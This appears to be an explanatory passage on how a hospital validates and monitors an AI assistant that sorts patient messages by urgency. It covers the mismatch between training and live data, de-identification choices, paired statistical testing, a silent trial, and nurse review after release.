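Staff begin by following 50 live messages through the system and comparing them with the training data.

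| Feature | Training messages | Live messages |
|---|---|---|
| Names | [NAME] | Real names and nicknames |
| Dates and ages | [DATE] | "since Tuesday", "I'm 67" |
| Earlier messages | Deleted | Quoted below the new one |
| Medication list | Complete | Up to eight hours out of date |

Placeholders are a poor choice because urgency can depend on the patient's age and on how long a symptom has lasted, and the replies need the right name. Sanitizing the live messages would make them resemble the training data but would hide details that the assistant needs. The hospital might accept that loss for better privacy if an outside company ran the model.

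The hospital still has the original messages, so it makes a better training set from them. It keeps the ages, adds the quoted messages and gives each person one surrogate name, with matching nicknames and initials. It moves each patient's dates by 52 or 104 weeks, which preserves the weekday and the season, so a fall on ice still has a winter date. An attacker could easily guess the real dates because there are so few possible shifts, but these messages will stay inside the hospital.

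After retraining, the assistant sorts 2,000 raw messages and their sanitized copies. It sorts the two versions differently in 44 pairs, compared with 12 when it receives the same text twice. In 31 of the 44, it marks the sanitized copy urgent and the raw message routine, and in the other 13 it does the reverse. McNemar's statistic is (31 − 13)² / 44 = 7.4, so the tendency to treat raw messages as less urgent is unlikely to be due to chance.

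Nurses read all 44 pairs and find that the list of surrogate surnames left out every name that is also a disease. When Mrs Parkinson writes about her fall, the assistant mistakes her signature for a diagnosis and treats the fall as part of a long-standing illness. The developer adds surnames such as Parkinson and Graves to the list, retrains the assistant and repeats the comparison with new messages.

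Before the final test, the hospital decides that the assistant may miss at most 0.5% of urgent messages. It may also mark at most 10% of routine messages urgent, because an assistant that marked everything urgent would never miss an urgent message. By the rule of three, the assistant must catch all of 600 urgent messages from different patients to show that it meets the first limit. Most of these are messages that nurses marked urgent in the past. The hospital adds messages from patients who needed emergency care within two days, because the nurses may have overlooked some of those.

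The assistant passes and begins a four-week silent trial. Staff save each live input and later extract the same messages from the archive, as the Michigan team did. They find that some patients send only a photograph, which the archive leaves out. In those cases, the assistant has been receiving an empty message and marking it routine. The hospital decides to send those messages directly to a nurse.

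At release, the assistant may only move messages forward in the queue, and nurses approve every reply. Each week, a nurse reads 300 random messages that the assistant marked routine. If the assistant misses no more than 0.5% of urgent messages, fewer than 5% of these weekly samples would contain an urgent message, so finding even one is reason to pause the sorting and investigate.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence. Ten clean weeks, or 3,000 messages, only show that at most about 0.1% of the messages marked routine are urgent. The assistant marks about 970 messages a day as routine, so it could be missing almost one urgent message a day. The hospital therefore also reviews the routine-marked messages of every patient who needs emergency care within the next two days. Before installing a new version of the assistant, it runs recent messages through both versions and has nurses read the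 cases where they disagree. It restarts the count of clean weeks with each new version or redesign of the message form.
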